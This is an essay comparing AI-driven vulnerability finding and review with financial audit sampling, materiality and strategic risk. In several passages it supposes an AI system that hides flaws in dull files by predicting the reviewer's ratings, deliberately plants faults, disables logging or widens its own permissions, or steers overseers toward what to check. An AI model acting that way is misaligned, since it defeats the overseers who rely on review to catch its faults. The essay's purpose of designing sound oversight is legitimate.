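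Scanning all 35,000 files meant nobody had to choose which files to check, but someone still had to decide which of the several hundred resulting reports deserved attention. AISLE relied on a small model's confidence to decide. A person could plausibly read all of the reports, but any real flaws among those AISLE left unread are still as hard to tell from the false ones as before.

### Letting a model choose the files

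Mythos Preview also chose which files to search first without a person's help. Carlini and colleagues had the model rate every file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants might get a 1, while one that reads raw data from the internet or checks passwords might get a 5. Separate copies of the model then searched individual files, starting with the highest-rated. Each copy could run the program to test suspected bugs. Finally, another copy checked whether each reported bug was real and important.

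A person chose the project, and the model chose where to look within it. The procedure splits one open search into many smaller ones and ends with a directed check of each report. This suggests that directed checks can be useful even to an overseer who starts without a suspicion, because a model can supply one.

Such ratings are only as good as the model's ability to recognize risky files. Files rated 1 are searched last, and may never be searched if the money runs out first, so flaws in them can be missed. Measuring how often this happens would require searching the low-rated files as thoroughly as the others. Financial auditors face the same difficulty because they also check the riskiest entries more heavily.

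The danger is greater when an AI system wrote the code and may be trying to hide something. It could put a flaw in a file that looks dull, especially if it can predict how the reviewing model assigns its ratings. The FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws don't test this, because they were accidents in code that handles network data, an obvious place to look.

Semgrep prefers to have a conventional program with fixed rules pick out suspicious code for a model to examine, and says this consistently works better than giving the model a whole file. Fixed rules are easier to inspect than a model's rating, but they will miss any kind of flaw that their authors didn't think to describe.

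Semgrep sells a code scanner, so this conclusion suits its business. AISLE's emphasis on the system around the model also suits its business, because it sells such a system. Anthropic sells the models. AISLE published its models' answers and its scanner, and Semgrep published its run-by-run scores, so readers can check some of the evidence.

Which model reviews best also depends on the kind of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* describes a later test on web software that fails to check whether users are entitled to the records they request. Mythos came 15th out of 17 for recall, and an older Claude model with the same precision found 69% more of the flaws. The comparison was uneven, because Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method and ran it in a product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once. Still, a model that excels at finding memory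 errors may be mediocre at reviewing access rules, and an overseer who doesn't know what kind of flaw to expect can't choose a model suited to it.

### More reports than people can check

Automated search leaves people with the reports. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the possible flaws that its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. On 2 November 2026, the figures were:

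| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

On 8 October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported just over 29,000 possible flaws, of which about 6,000 had been reviewed. By early November, the models had found several thousand more, but people had reviewed only a few hundred more. Outside firms had by then reviewed only about 17% of the total, leaving more than 31,000 waiting. Anthropic describes itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

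Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a harsher review by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that maintainers had received but not fixed. Between September and November, Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the ledger but only 15 fixes. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), VulnCheck's count is much lower than Anthropic's 629 because it includes only flaws with the status "fixed" in the ledger, while Anthropic's includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a repair. By either count, maintainers had repaired no more than about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

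Delay explains part of this, since repairs take time and many of the reports were recent. But the reports also vary in how much work they create. In an early trial of Anthropic's new service, which sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them, security testers judged 97 reports of serious flaws. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other reports or known problems, and one was wrong (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*).

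The results were very different for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. According to Poireault, its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, analysed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 weren't security flaws. He confirmed six, all of low severity. One likely reason is that people and AI tools had already searched curl thoroughly, so fewer real flaws remained and a larger share of the reports were false, as the base-rate formula predicts. Another is that an outside tester asks whether a bug is real, while a maintainer also asks whether it matters in that program. Anthropic's 94.2% confirmation rate includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, and it covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed.

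Severity ratings show a similar gap. In April, Carlini and colleagues found that contractors hired by Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. But Garrity (2026) compared the model's ratings with those of the maintainers in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and found that the model had rated 91.5% of the flaws critical or high, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers know how people use their software, which a reviewer may not be able to tell from the code. If a model rates almost every flaw as serious, checking only the serious ones does little to shorten an overseer's list.

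A bug report needs hardly any human checking if the model supplies a test that makes the program crash, because anyone can run the test. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that an earlier model had found, and all were real because software that detects memory errors had filtered out the mistakes. This method works well for faults that a machine can demonstrate, but it would not work for a misleading claim in a scientific paper. Semgrep also warns that an overseer who accepts only flaws with a working demonstration will reject real ones that the model couldn't demonstrate.

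AI could also repair the flaws, though so far it does this less reliably. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws under a range of conditions. The models rarely blocked every known route of attack without breaking something else. Some repairs passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place, so a person relying on the tests would have thought the flaw was fixed.

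Even if people cleared the whole queue, they would not know how many flaws the models had missed. One clue is that Anthropic marked 1,654 of the ledger's 7,349 entries as duplicates of its own findings. Frequent duplicates could mean that few flaws remain, or that the models keep finding the same easy ones, as Dong's auditor did with faulty functions. The 26-year-old FreeBSD error is some evidence for the second explanation, because a very cheap model found it in code that people and other tools had searched many times.

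## Auditing a ledger: risk, materiality and sample size

Financial auditors also leave most entries unchecked, but they can estimate how much error remains. Suppose a company's accounts show that customers owe it $10 million across several thousand unpaid invoices. An auditor can test an invoice by asking the customer what it owes, or by looking for proof that the goods left the warehouse. Doing this for every invoice would usually cost too much, so the auditor checks a sample.

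In the United States, auditors of listed companies follow standards set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Many other countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The two sets treat sampling very similarly. In August, the IAASB (2026) proposed revisions to three ISAs, on audit evidence, analytical procedures and responses to risk, and is taking comments until 15 December. The proposals keep the risk-based approach described here.

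### How large an error matters

A misstatement is an error or fraud that makes an entry in the accounts wrong. It is material if it could change the decision of someone relying on the accounts. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* (2010) takes its test from the US Supreme Court, which asked whether a reasonable investor would probably have thought the fact significantly altered the "total mix" of information. To plan the work, the auditor has to express materiality as a sum of money. If the company makes $14 million a year in profit, the auditor might set materiality at 5% of that, or $700,000.

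The auditor sets a lower limit for each account, called the tolerable misstatement, because errors add up. An error of $400,000 in customer debts and another of $400,000 in the value of unsold stock would each be below $700,000, but together they would exceed it. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British edition of the international sampling standard, explains that the lower limit also leaves a margin for errors nobody detects. In this example, the tolerable misstatement for customer debts is $500,000. Two errors of $400,000 could still each fall below that figure, so the margin makes a material total less likely but doesn't rule it out.

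The 5% figure is only a rule of thumb. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), by staff of the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes a company whose errors overstate its profit by 4%. Its managers and auditor conclude that this is immaterial because it is below 5%. The staff reject that reasoning. They accept 5% as a first step, but say that relying on any percentage alone has no basis in law or in the accounting literature.

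A small error can be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, triggers a manager's bonus or conceals an illegal transaction. Suppose a company's bank can demand its loan back if the amount customers owe the company falls below $9.95 million, and a fake $60,000 invoice keeps the reported total at $10 million. The invoice is only 0.6% of the balance, but investors would want to know about it because the bank could demand repayment without it.

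According to the SEC staff, intent may be strong evidence that a misstatement is material, because managers presumably falsify a figure when they expect investors to care about it. A deliberate misstatement is not automatically material, however. The staff also warn against letting errors cancel out. If a company exaggerates its revenue and its expenses by the same amount, its profit is correct but its accounts may still mislead.

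Auditors have no good method for finding errors like the $60,000 invoice. The PCAOB tells them to stay alert for misstatements that matter for reasons other than size, but acknowledges that designing procedures to detect them is ordinarily not practical. The calculations that follow all concern large sums.

### The audit risk model

Auditors usually think about the chance of missing a material misstatement as a product of three risks:

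*audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk*

The PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) defines the three components of audit risk. Inherent risk is how prone a figure is to material misstatement before anyone checks it. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks will fail to prevent or catch the misstatement in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures will then miss it. The first two belong to the company, so the auditor can only assess them, but the auditor can lower detection risk by doing more or better work. If the auditor wants an audit risk of 5% and puts inherent risk at 100% and control risk at 50%, detection risk can be at most 10%.

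The formula is less exact than it looks. When auditors set inherent and control risk both at 100%, they mean that they are relying entirely on their own tests, and not on the nature of the account or the company's controls. Taken literally, those values would mean that a material misstatement was certain, in which case a clean sample couldn't reassure anyone.

The chance that the accounts are wrong after a clean audit is higher than the 5% audit risk. Suppose inherent and control risk multiply to 50% and detection risk is 10%. Out of 100 such audits, 50 have no material misstatement and five miss one, so 5 of the 55 clean results, or about 9%, are wrong. The base rate matters here just as it does for an AI reviewer's reports.

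### Sampling dollars instead of invoices

An auditor who picked invoices at random could spend most of the time checking small ones. The usual alternative is to treat a $10 million balance as 10 million separate dollars, select some of them, and check the whole invoice that each selected dollar belongs to.

If fake invoices make up $500,000 of the balance, each randomly chosen dollar has a 5% chance of belonging to one. The chance that 60 chosen dollars all miss is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, or 4.6%. So if the auditor checks 60 items and finds nothing wrong, a $500,000 exaggeration would be a surprise. Auditors get the same answer from a table of factors, and for 95% confidence with no errors expected the factor is about 3:

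*sample size = factor × balance ÷ tolerable misstatement = 3 × $10 million ÷ $500,000 = 60*

This works out at about one dollar in every $167,000. The auditor starts at a random point in the first $167,000 and moves forward $167,000 at a time. Any invoice for at least $167,000 is certain to be selected, while a $10,000 invoice has a 6% chance. The fake $60,000 invoice has a 36% chance, so the audit would probably miss it.

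*AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on sampling, uses the same arithmetic for testing a company's controls. If 60 checks find no failures, an auditor may conclude that the failure rate is probably below 5%, but two or more failures would leave too much doubt. The standard also notes that the number of items in the ledger has almost no effect on the sample size unless the ledger is very small. A $10 billion balance would also need 60 items if the auditor could tolerate errors in 5% of it. Halving the tolerable share would double the sample.

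An error in the sample suggests that there are others among the invoices the auditor didn't check. One completely fake invoice among the 60 would suggest that the whole balance is overstated by about $167,000. With 95% confidence, the auditor could say only that the overstatement was below about $790,000. Because that limit is well over the tolerable $500,000, the auditor would have to do more work or ask the company to investigate.

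Sampling dollars is a poor way to find debts that were recorded at too low an amount or not recorded at all. An invoice recorded at $1,000 that should have been $100,000 has a 0.6% chance of selection, and an unrecorded sale has none. The PCAOB suggests looking for unrecorded sales by sampling shipping documents and checking that each shipment was recorded as a sale in the ledger. The auditor therefore needs to know what kind of error to look for, though not which invoice is wrong.

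### When the auditor assumes less risk

The auditor needs all 60 items only if nothing else provides any reassurance. Often something does. If sales rose by 3% and unpaid invoices by 40%, for example, a simple comparison would show that something needs explaining. Auditors call such comparisons analytical procedures. The PCAOB gives a formula for how much risk the sample can then carry:

*risk allowed for the sample = audit risk ÷ (inherent risk × control risk × chance that analytical procedures miss the error)*

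The table applies this to the $10 million balance, with an audit risk of 5% and inherent risk at 100%. Sample sizes are approximate.

| Chance that the company's controls miss a material error | Chance that analytical procedures miss it | Risk allowed for the sample | Items to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 5% | 60 |
| 50% | 100% | 10% | 46 |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 32 |
| 50% | 30% | 33% | 22 |
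| 30% | 30% | 56% | 12 |
| 10% | 50% | 100% | 0 |

Every row has the same overall audit risk in theory, so an auditor can check a dozen items in a well-run part of the business and spend the time saved on a part that looks riskier. This approach, called risk-based sampling, puts more effort where errors are more likely or more costly.

Checking fewer items is justified only if the risk assessment is right. Suppose the auditor checks 22 items, believing that the company's controls catch half of all material errors and that analytical procedures catch 70% of the rest. But a manager can override the controls, and the fake invoices rise in line with reported sales, so the analytical procedures show nothing unusual. The sample is then the only protection, and it would miss a $500,000 fraud about a third of the time. A sample of 12 would miss it more than half the time.

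An error in the sample can reveal that the risk assessment was wrong, and the PCAOB expects auditors to revise the assessment when this happens. But an auditor who wrongly judges the risk to be low takes a smaller sample, which is less likely to contain an error that would reveal the mistake. The SEC's *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* warns that concentrating risk assessment on error can bias auditors, and a manager who knows the audit plan can exploit its gaps.

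### Examining an error and missing it

All these figures describe sampling risk, the chance of a wrong conclusion because the items examined don't represent the rest. Non-sampling risk is the chance of a wrong conclusion for any other reason. For example, the auditor might accept a forged delivery note, or look for unrecorded debts by contacting only the customers already in the ledger. Checking every invoice would remove the sampling risk but would not prevent either mistake.

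The PCAOB considers that good planning and supervision can make non-sampling risk negligible, and its formula assumes that they have. If an auditor recognises only 80% of the errors examined, a sample of 60 items leaves a risk of about 9% instead of 5%, and the auditor would need 75 items to bring it back to about 5%. Separate experiments have studied how often experienced auditors overlook errors. For AI reviewers, the assumption that non-sampling risk is negligible can fail badly, as it did for Dong's code auditor.

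Software can now check whole sets of records that auditors used to sample. Vasudevan and Natarajan (2026), in *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence*, tested this on 500 credit card statements from one issuer. An AI model read the balance, minimum payment and due date from each statement, and a program compared them with the issuer's internal records. The program reported six mismatches, and auditors confirmed them all. If the mismatches were on six different statements, a random sample of 60 statements would have missed all six nearly half the time.

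Vasudevan and Natarajan conclude that testing everything eliminated sampling risk. This is true of their comparison, but non-sampling risk remains. They manually checked the model's reading of only 20 statements, and even a perfect result on 20 can't rule out errors in more than a tenth of the 500. The comparison itself is better evidence that the model read accurately, because misreading many correct statements would have produced false mismatches with the records, and there were none.

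More seriously, the program can only find differences between the statements and the records. If the issuer charged the wrong interest rate and both documents contain the resulting balance, the program will miss the error. A person reading a small sample might notice the rate if they thought to check it.

Audit firms may not know how much their automated tools help. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), Britain's audit regulator reviewed the six largest UK firms and found that none formally monitored how these tools affected audit quality. ISCA's *International News* reports that the IAASB published its first guide to managing the quality of AI tools in audits only on 11 November 2026.

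### Ten thousand code changes

The same arithmetic applies to code. Suppose an AI system has made 10,000 changes to a company's software, and an overseer wants to check that fewer than 0.5% of them, or 50 changes, contain serious faults. The factor is still 3, so the sample size is 3 divided by 0.005, or 600. If a perfect reviewer checks 600 changes chosen at random and finds no serious faults, the overseer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%.

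A reviewer that recognises only 40% of serious faults would have to check about 1,500 items, because 3 divided by (0.005 × 0.4) is 1,500. That is two and a half times as many as a perfect reviewer would need to support an equally strong conclusion about the fault rate. But the overseer has to know that the reviewer's recognition rate is 40%. If it is really 10%, the reviewer would find nothing in 1,500 checks 47% of the time, even with 50 serious faults present. Tests with planted faults may overstate the recognition rate, as the experiments on scientific papers suggest.

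A review can also find no faults when many remain. If the 10,000 changes contained 25 serious faults, a perfect reviewer who checked 600 changes would have about a one-in-five chance of finding none of them. That may be acceptable to an overseer who mainly cares about overall quality.

Random sampling isn't acceptable if a single fault could be a disaster. Suppose one of the 10,000 changes lets outsiders log in without a password. A random sample of 600 has a 6% chance of including it. The second reviewer recognises it 40% of the time, so the chance of catching it is 2.4%. Having that reviewer read all 10,000 changes once, as AISLE's scanner did with FreeBSD's files, raises the chance only to 40%.

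More readings help if each one has an independent 40% chance of catching a given fault. The chance of catching it at least once in *k* readings is then 1 − 0.6^*k*, which reaches 95% at six readings. But a reviewer could average 40% by catching half of all faults 80% of the time and never catching the other half. A single reading gives the same score in both cases, so the overseer can't tell them apart without repeating the test.

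| Readings of all 10,000 changes | Chance of catching the fault if misses are independent | Chance if the reviewer can never see half of all faults | Sound changes wrongly reported at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 500 |
| 2 | 64% | 48% | 980 |
| 4 | 87% | 50% | 1,900 |
| 6 | 95% | 50% | 2,600 |

Dong's repeated readings of code look more like the third column. The last column assumes that each reading wrongly reports 5% of sound changes, independently of the others. If a reviewer also tends to repeat its false alarms, the overseer would have fewer of them to check. With fully independent readings, the overseer would have to check about 2,600 false alarms for a 95% chance of finding one real fault.

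Using different reviewers should help if they miss different faults. An AI reviewer built on the same model that wrote the code may not help much, because whatever caused the model to make a mistake could also keep it from detecting that mistake. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* proposes counting an AI assessor as less than one independent opinion when it shares an underlying model with the system it assesses.

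The overseer could also concentrate the checks on the riskiest changes, as a financial auditor would. Suppose 1,000 of the changes affect passwords or permissions, and the overseer is 80% sure that the dangerous fault is among them. Using all 600 checks on those changes raises the chance of catching it from 2.4% to 19%. But the overseer will miss the fault if it is in one of the other 9,000 changes.

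The FRC standard lets auditors divide a ledger into groups in this way, but results from one group apply only to that group. The overseer could move 100 of the 600 checks to random changes among the other 9,000. This would lower the chance of catching the dangerous fault from 19% to 16%. If those 100 checks found no serious faults, the overseer could rule out only a serious-fault rate of 7.5% or more in that group, because the reviewer misses so many faults. A small number of random checks can show that serious faults are common in the low-risk group, but they are very unlikely to find a single bad change in it.

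### What could count as material in an AI's work

Sampling dollars works well because financial errors add up. Ten fake invoices for $50,000 each overstate the balance as much as one for $500,000, and in either case the sample is very likely to include a fake invoice. Larger overstatements are also easier to catch. Errors in code have no common unit like the dollar. Fifty slow web pages don't add up to a stolen password file, and the change that exposes the passwords may be a single line long. An overseer could weight each change by the damage it might do, but choosing the weights would again require a risk assessment.

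Setting the tolerable number of grave faults at zero doesn't help. The sample size formula divides by the tolerable amount, so as that amount approaches zero, the sample grows until it includes everything. Even then, a reviewer who doesn't recognize every fault may miss a grave one. An overseer who can't tolerate even one grave fault needs protection besides review, such as limits on what any single change can affect.

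The SEC staff's list of reasons why small errors matter is probably a better model for AI oversight than a percentage threshold. A similar list for AI might include any change that disables logging or widens the system's own permissions. Such changes may do little immediate harm, but they make later errors harder for the overseer to catch.

Intent would belong on the list too. The PCAOB says that fraud ordinarily requires auditors to consider broader implications than an honest error does. If an overseer finds that an AI system deliberately planted a fault, all 10,000 changes become suspect, because the same system wrote them. The 0.5% calculation would then mean little, since it treats the faults as similar accidents.

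There is no agreed standard yet. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out that regulators have at least some numerical tests for fairness. One is the four-fifths rule, which treats a hiring process as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. Much safety research, they say, still assumes that people know unsafe behaviour when they see it, but an auditor can't calculate a sample size from that assumption.

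### Levels of assurance for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of outside audit for the companies that build the most capable AI. Its cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length and cost | What auditors can examine | What they still have to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | One system, mostly from outside, and some internal documents | That the company's statements are largely true |
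| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Several systems in more depth, samples of logs, internal records and staff interviews | That the areas sampled are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them |
| 3, high | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | Any model, decision or process, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
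| 4, very high | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | Computer hardware and tamper-evident logs, with unannounced inspections | That nobody has an entirely new way of evading the checks |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for such companies and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

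A financial auditor's 95% confidence comes from the size of a random sample. These levels have no such percentage, and mainly describe how much the auditors have to take on trust. At level 2, auditors can reproduce some of a company's safety tests and find that its staff ran them properly, but they can't estimate how many of the other tests were run improperly unless they chose the sample at random. For the highest levels, Brundage and colleagues recommend random sampling of logs as one of several safeguards against a company withholding information.

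Auditors also have a method for finding things that are missing from the records. If a company trains a powerful model in secret, no sample of its disclosed models will include it, just as no sample of recorded invoices includes an unrecorded sale. Auditors at level 3 would compare the company's use of computing power with the training it has disclosed, for the same reason that financial auditors check shipping documents against the sales ledger. They wouldn't need to suspect a particular model, but they would need complete records of the computing power.

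AI companies could also have their own staff audit them. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose an internal audit team that reports to the board. The team would set its priorities by assessing the company's risks rather than visiting each department in turn. It could examine the models, the surrounding systems such as access controls and monitoring, or how managers make decisions about safety.

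Audits of the models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual check could miss two or three releases. Audits of decision-making stay valid for longer, but a company can follow a sound approval process and still approve a dangerous model if its tests miss the danger. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance alone.

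*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed research on audits of whole AI systems, including how their parts work together, and found that over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. More than half of the documents didn't specify who the auditor would be. In *Auditing of AI*, Mökander (2023) warns that the comparison between AI audits and financial audits "only goes so far", because people can carry over assumptions that don't fit.

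One problem seems to carry over from financial auditing to AI oversight. A company that ranks a danger as low will audit it rarely, so it may take a long time to learn that the ranking was wrong. The financial auditor who checked 22 invoices instead of 60 was in the same position, but could calculate what the mistake would cost.

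## When managers know where auditors look

A risk ranking that is accurate when an auditor draws it up can be wrong by the time the audit begins, because managers can respond to it. If a manager expects the auditor to spend most of the time on sales and unsold stock, the manager has reason to put a false entry in an account that auditors rarely examine, such as prepaid rent. Researchers call this strategic risk. Non-strategic risk is the chance of an honest error, which varies between accounts regardless of what the auditor does.

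*Risk-Based Auditing, Strategic Prompts, and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk* (Bowlin, 2011) describes a laboratory game in which some participants played auditors and others played managers. The auditors had limited resources to divide among several accounts, and the managers could override an account and misstate it. The auditors concentrated on the accounts where honest errors were likely and neglected the supposedly low-risk ones. The managers took advantage by overriding the low-risk accounts more often than the error-prone ones.

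Bowlin also asked some of the auditors to predict what the managers expected them to check and how the managers would respond. These auditors put more resources into the low-risk accounts. According to *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk?*, the thesis on this experiment, they also used more resources overall, and almost all of the increase went to the low-risk accounts. The question had a similar effect whether the auditors had many resources or few.

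The question doesn't tell an auditor which account is false, so an overseer could ask it without suspecting anything in particular. In the software tests, somebody had to know which function was faulty before pointing to it. But Bowlin's auditors made the extra checks with resources they would otherwise have left unused. Real audit teams rarely have hours to spare, so they would have to take some of the time from the risky accounts.

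### A game with two accounts

A made-up game shows how an auditor could divide their time between accounts. A company has a risky account and a quiet one, and the auditor has time to check only one of them. The manager can misstate either account or neither. The manager gains 10 from an undetected misstatement in the risky account or 6 from one in the quiet account, and loses 20 if caught. In this first version, the auditor always recognises a misstatement in the account they check.

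If the auditor checks the risky account with probability *p*, the manager's average gain is:

*from misstating the risky account: 10 × (1 − p) − 20 × p = 10 − 30p*

*from misstating the quiet account: 6 × p − 20 × (1 − p) = 26p − 20*

If an auditor checks the risky account 90% of the time, a manager who misstates it loses 17 on average, but one who misstates the quiet account gains 3.4. If the auditor checks the risky account about 54% of the time, misstating either account loses about 6, so a manager who cares only about the average gain will report honestly.

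Any figure between 33% and 77%, not just 54%, makes both misstatements unprofitable, so the auditor can favour the account with more honest errors. Suppose these errors occur in 10% of risky accounts and 1% of quiet ones, so that 100 audits contain 11 on average.

| How often the auditor checks the risky account | Manager's gain from misstating the risky account | Manager's gain from misstating the quiet account | Honest errors found per 100 audits |
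|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −20 | 6 | 10.0 |
| 90% | −17 | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| 75% | −12.5 | −0.5 | 7.8 |
| 54% | −6.2 | −6.0 | 5.9 |
| 30% | 1 | −12.2 | 3.7 |

Going from 90% to 75% means the auditor finds about 1.4 fewer honest errors per 100 audits, but it removes the manager's profit. Going on to 54% misses almost two more and adds a margin of safety in case the auditor has misjudged what the manager stands to gain. So risk-based checking is still sensible here, but the auditor has to stop well short of the split that finds the most honest errors.

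The choice also has to be unpredictable each time. An auditor who checks the risky account in even years and the quiet one in odd years checks each account half the time on average, but a manager who notices the pattern can misstate the unchecked account every year. And the manager has to believe that the quiet account might be next, because random checks kept secret may catch fraud but can't discourage it.

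### What draws auditors to the risky accounts

Bowlin's auditors may have needed prompting to make this modest but effective shift in checking because a difference in error risk gives people an easy rule to follow. *Contrast Effects and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk of Fraud* describes an experiment in which auditors divided resources among accounts. When the accounts differed in their risk of honest error, the auditors relied on that difference and paid relatively little attention to the managers' incentives. With equal error risk across accounts, they responded more to information such as the penalty a manager would face if caught.

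But the auditors worked harder when the penalties were large, whereas game theory predicts the opposite. In the two-account game, doubling the penalty to 40 would reduce how often the auditor had to check each account to deter misstatement, from 33% to 20% of the time for the risky account and from 23% to 13% for the quiet one. Perhaps a large penalty makes auditors think of fraud. Whatever the reason, getting auditors to think about managers' motives doesn't guarantee that they will reason correctly about them.

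Managers can also influence where auditors look. In *Managing Audits to Manage Earnings*, Luippold (2009) tested the effect of managers steering auditors towards accounts that contain no errors. These auditors were unlikely to find the error planted elsewhere. A hint from the people under audit can therefore be worse than no hint. An overseer who asks an AI system which parts of its own work to check runs a similar risk.

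Knowing how an auditor thinks can also deter managers from fraud. Utah State University's *New Study Finds Audit “Signals” Can Deter Fraud Before It Happens* (2025) summarises a study by Sealy and Simon of how managers respond to this knowledge. The simplest auditors follow standard procedures. More strategic ones consider how managers might manipulate the accounts, and the most strategic also consider how managers might react to the audit plan. Managers told they faced either of the more strategic kinds saw a higher risk of being caught and were less likely to commit fraud. Queen's University's *Changes in Audit Attitudes Keep Managers Honest* describes another experiment, which links less predictable auditing and tougher attitudes among auditors to lower levels of creative accounting.

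University of Alabama's *Auditors can prevent fraud just by tipping their hand* explains that managers in Sealy and Simon's study who still chose fraud put more effort into concealing it, which made it harder to detect. Auditors would then find fewer frauds both because fewer exist and because the remaining ones are better hidden. Anyone who judged the policy by the number of frauds found would overestimate how well it worked.

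### Auditors respond to checks too

The PCAOB, which writes the US audit standards, also inspects completed audits. It chooses most of its inspections by risk, so audit firms are in much the same position as the managers they audit. A majority of US audit partners try to predict which of their audits the PCAOB will inspect, according to a survey cited by Bhaskar in *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?* They can probably predict this fairly well. The model in *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process* uses only public data, such as changes of auditor and corrections to past accounts, and its predictions for clients of the Big Four audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) closely matched the actual inspections.

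Bhaskar tested the consequences in another laboratory game. Over 20 rounds, each participant audited two clients, one of which was more likely to have misstated its accounts. Effort was costly and limited. In half of the conditions there were no inspections, and in the other half an inspector might check the participant's work and was more likely to choose the riskier client. Bhaskar set the payoffs so that the most profitable decisions were the same with and without inspections.

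Inspections increased effort, but only on the riskier client. On the safer client, participants approved the accounts despite a strong warning that they were materially wrong more often than they did without inspections. They already had the warning, so choosing a better place to look wouldn't have helped. Bhaskar's analysis suggests that inspections made participants anxious and that the anxiety drew their attention to the riskier client. A supplementary study suggests that the harm occurs mainly when auditors are short of resources.

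The same thing happens between the accounts of a single company. Detzen, Gold and Wright gave 182 experienced auditors a planning task and varied how likely inspectors were to examine an account. The auditors assigned more hours to that account when an inspection was more likely, and they took those hours from the other accounts, even ones with a high risk of misstatement. An AI reviewer trained or graded on a narrow set of checks could plausibly develop the same bias toward what those checks cover.

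Risk-based inspection may still do more good than harm. Wilkins, an accounting professor interviewed for the University of Kansas's *PCAOB risk-based inspection consequences evaluated using new model*, found more benefits than drawbacks in how auditors respond to it, and questioned why the PCAOB had added more random selections without evidence that the old approach was failing. Eutsler (2016), in *Under-Researched Areas of Audit Quality*, found signs that clients with the highest chance of inspection had better audits of their revenue in the year after inspectors criticised that work, which fits Bhaskar's result for the riskier client. The disagreement is about how much damage occurs among clients that inspectors seldom visit, and risk-based inspections collect very little evidence about them.

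### Choosing at random

Random selection could help because it gives every audit some chance of inspection and shows how common problems are outside the high-risk group. At the largest firms, the PCAOB chose roughly three-quarters of its inspections between 2022 and 2024 by risk and about a fifth at random. Its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) gives results for both groups, some of which are estimates. A serious deficiency means inspectors believe the auditor had too little evidence to support its opinion.

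| Year and method of selection | Serious deficiency | Any deficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, random | 39% | 67% |
| 2023, by risk | 40% | 67% |
| 2024, random | 19% | 76% |
| 2024, by risk | 37% | 74% |

In 2023, audits the PCAOB chose for their risk were about as likely to have serious deficiencies as other audits. The PCAOB may have ranked risk poorly, or it may have ranked it well and auditors, expecting inspections, had put enough extra work into the risky audits to make them no worse than the rest. Bhaskar's experiment makes the second explanation plausible, but we can't tell from these figures which is right. In 2024, the risk-based picks were about twice as likely as other audits to have serious deficiencies, so the ranking seems to have been much more useful.

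Some of that change may be due to chance, which could easily move the rate by ten percentage points because the random group probably contained only 50 to 75 audits a year. The two groups might also contain different mixes of firms. In 2024, the rate of serious deficiencies was 20% at the Big Four and 61% at independent firms small enough to be inspected every three years.

A deficiency is a fault in the audit, and the accounts may still be correct, so the number of deficiencies isn't an estimate of how many companies have misstated their accounts.

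PCAOB inspectors also sometimes pick areas of an audit that are more routine, or that they have seldom reviewed before, and vary the choice from year to year. They found deficiencies in 14% of these areas in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, and expected to classify all of the deficiencies as serious. Many involved accruals (costs a company has incurred but not yet paid), debt or ordinary expenses. An inspector who followed only the usual risk ranking would have missed many of them.

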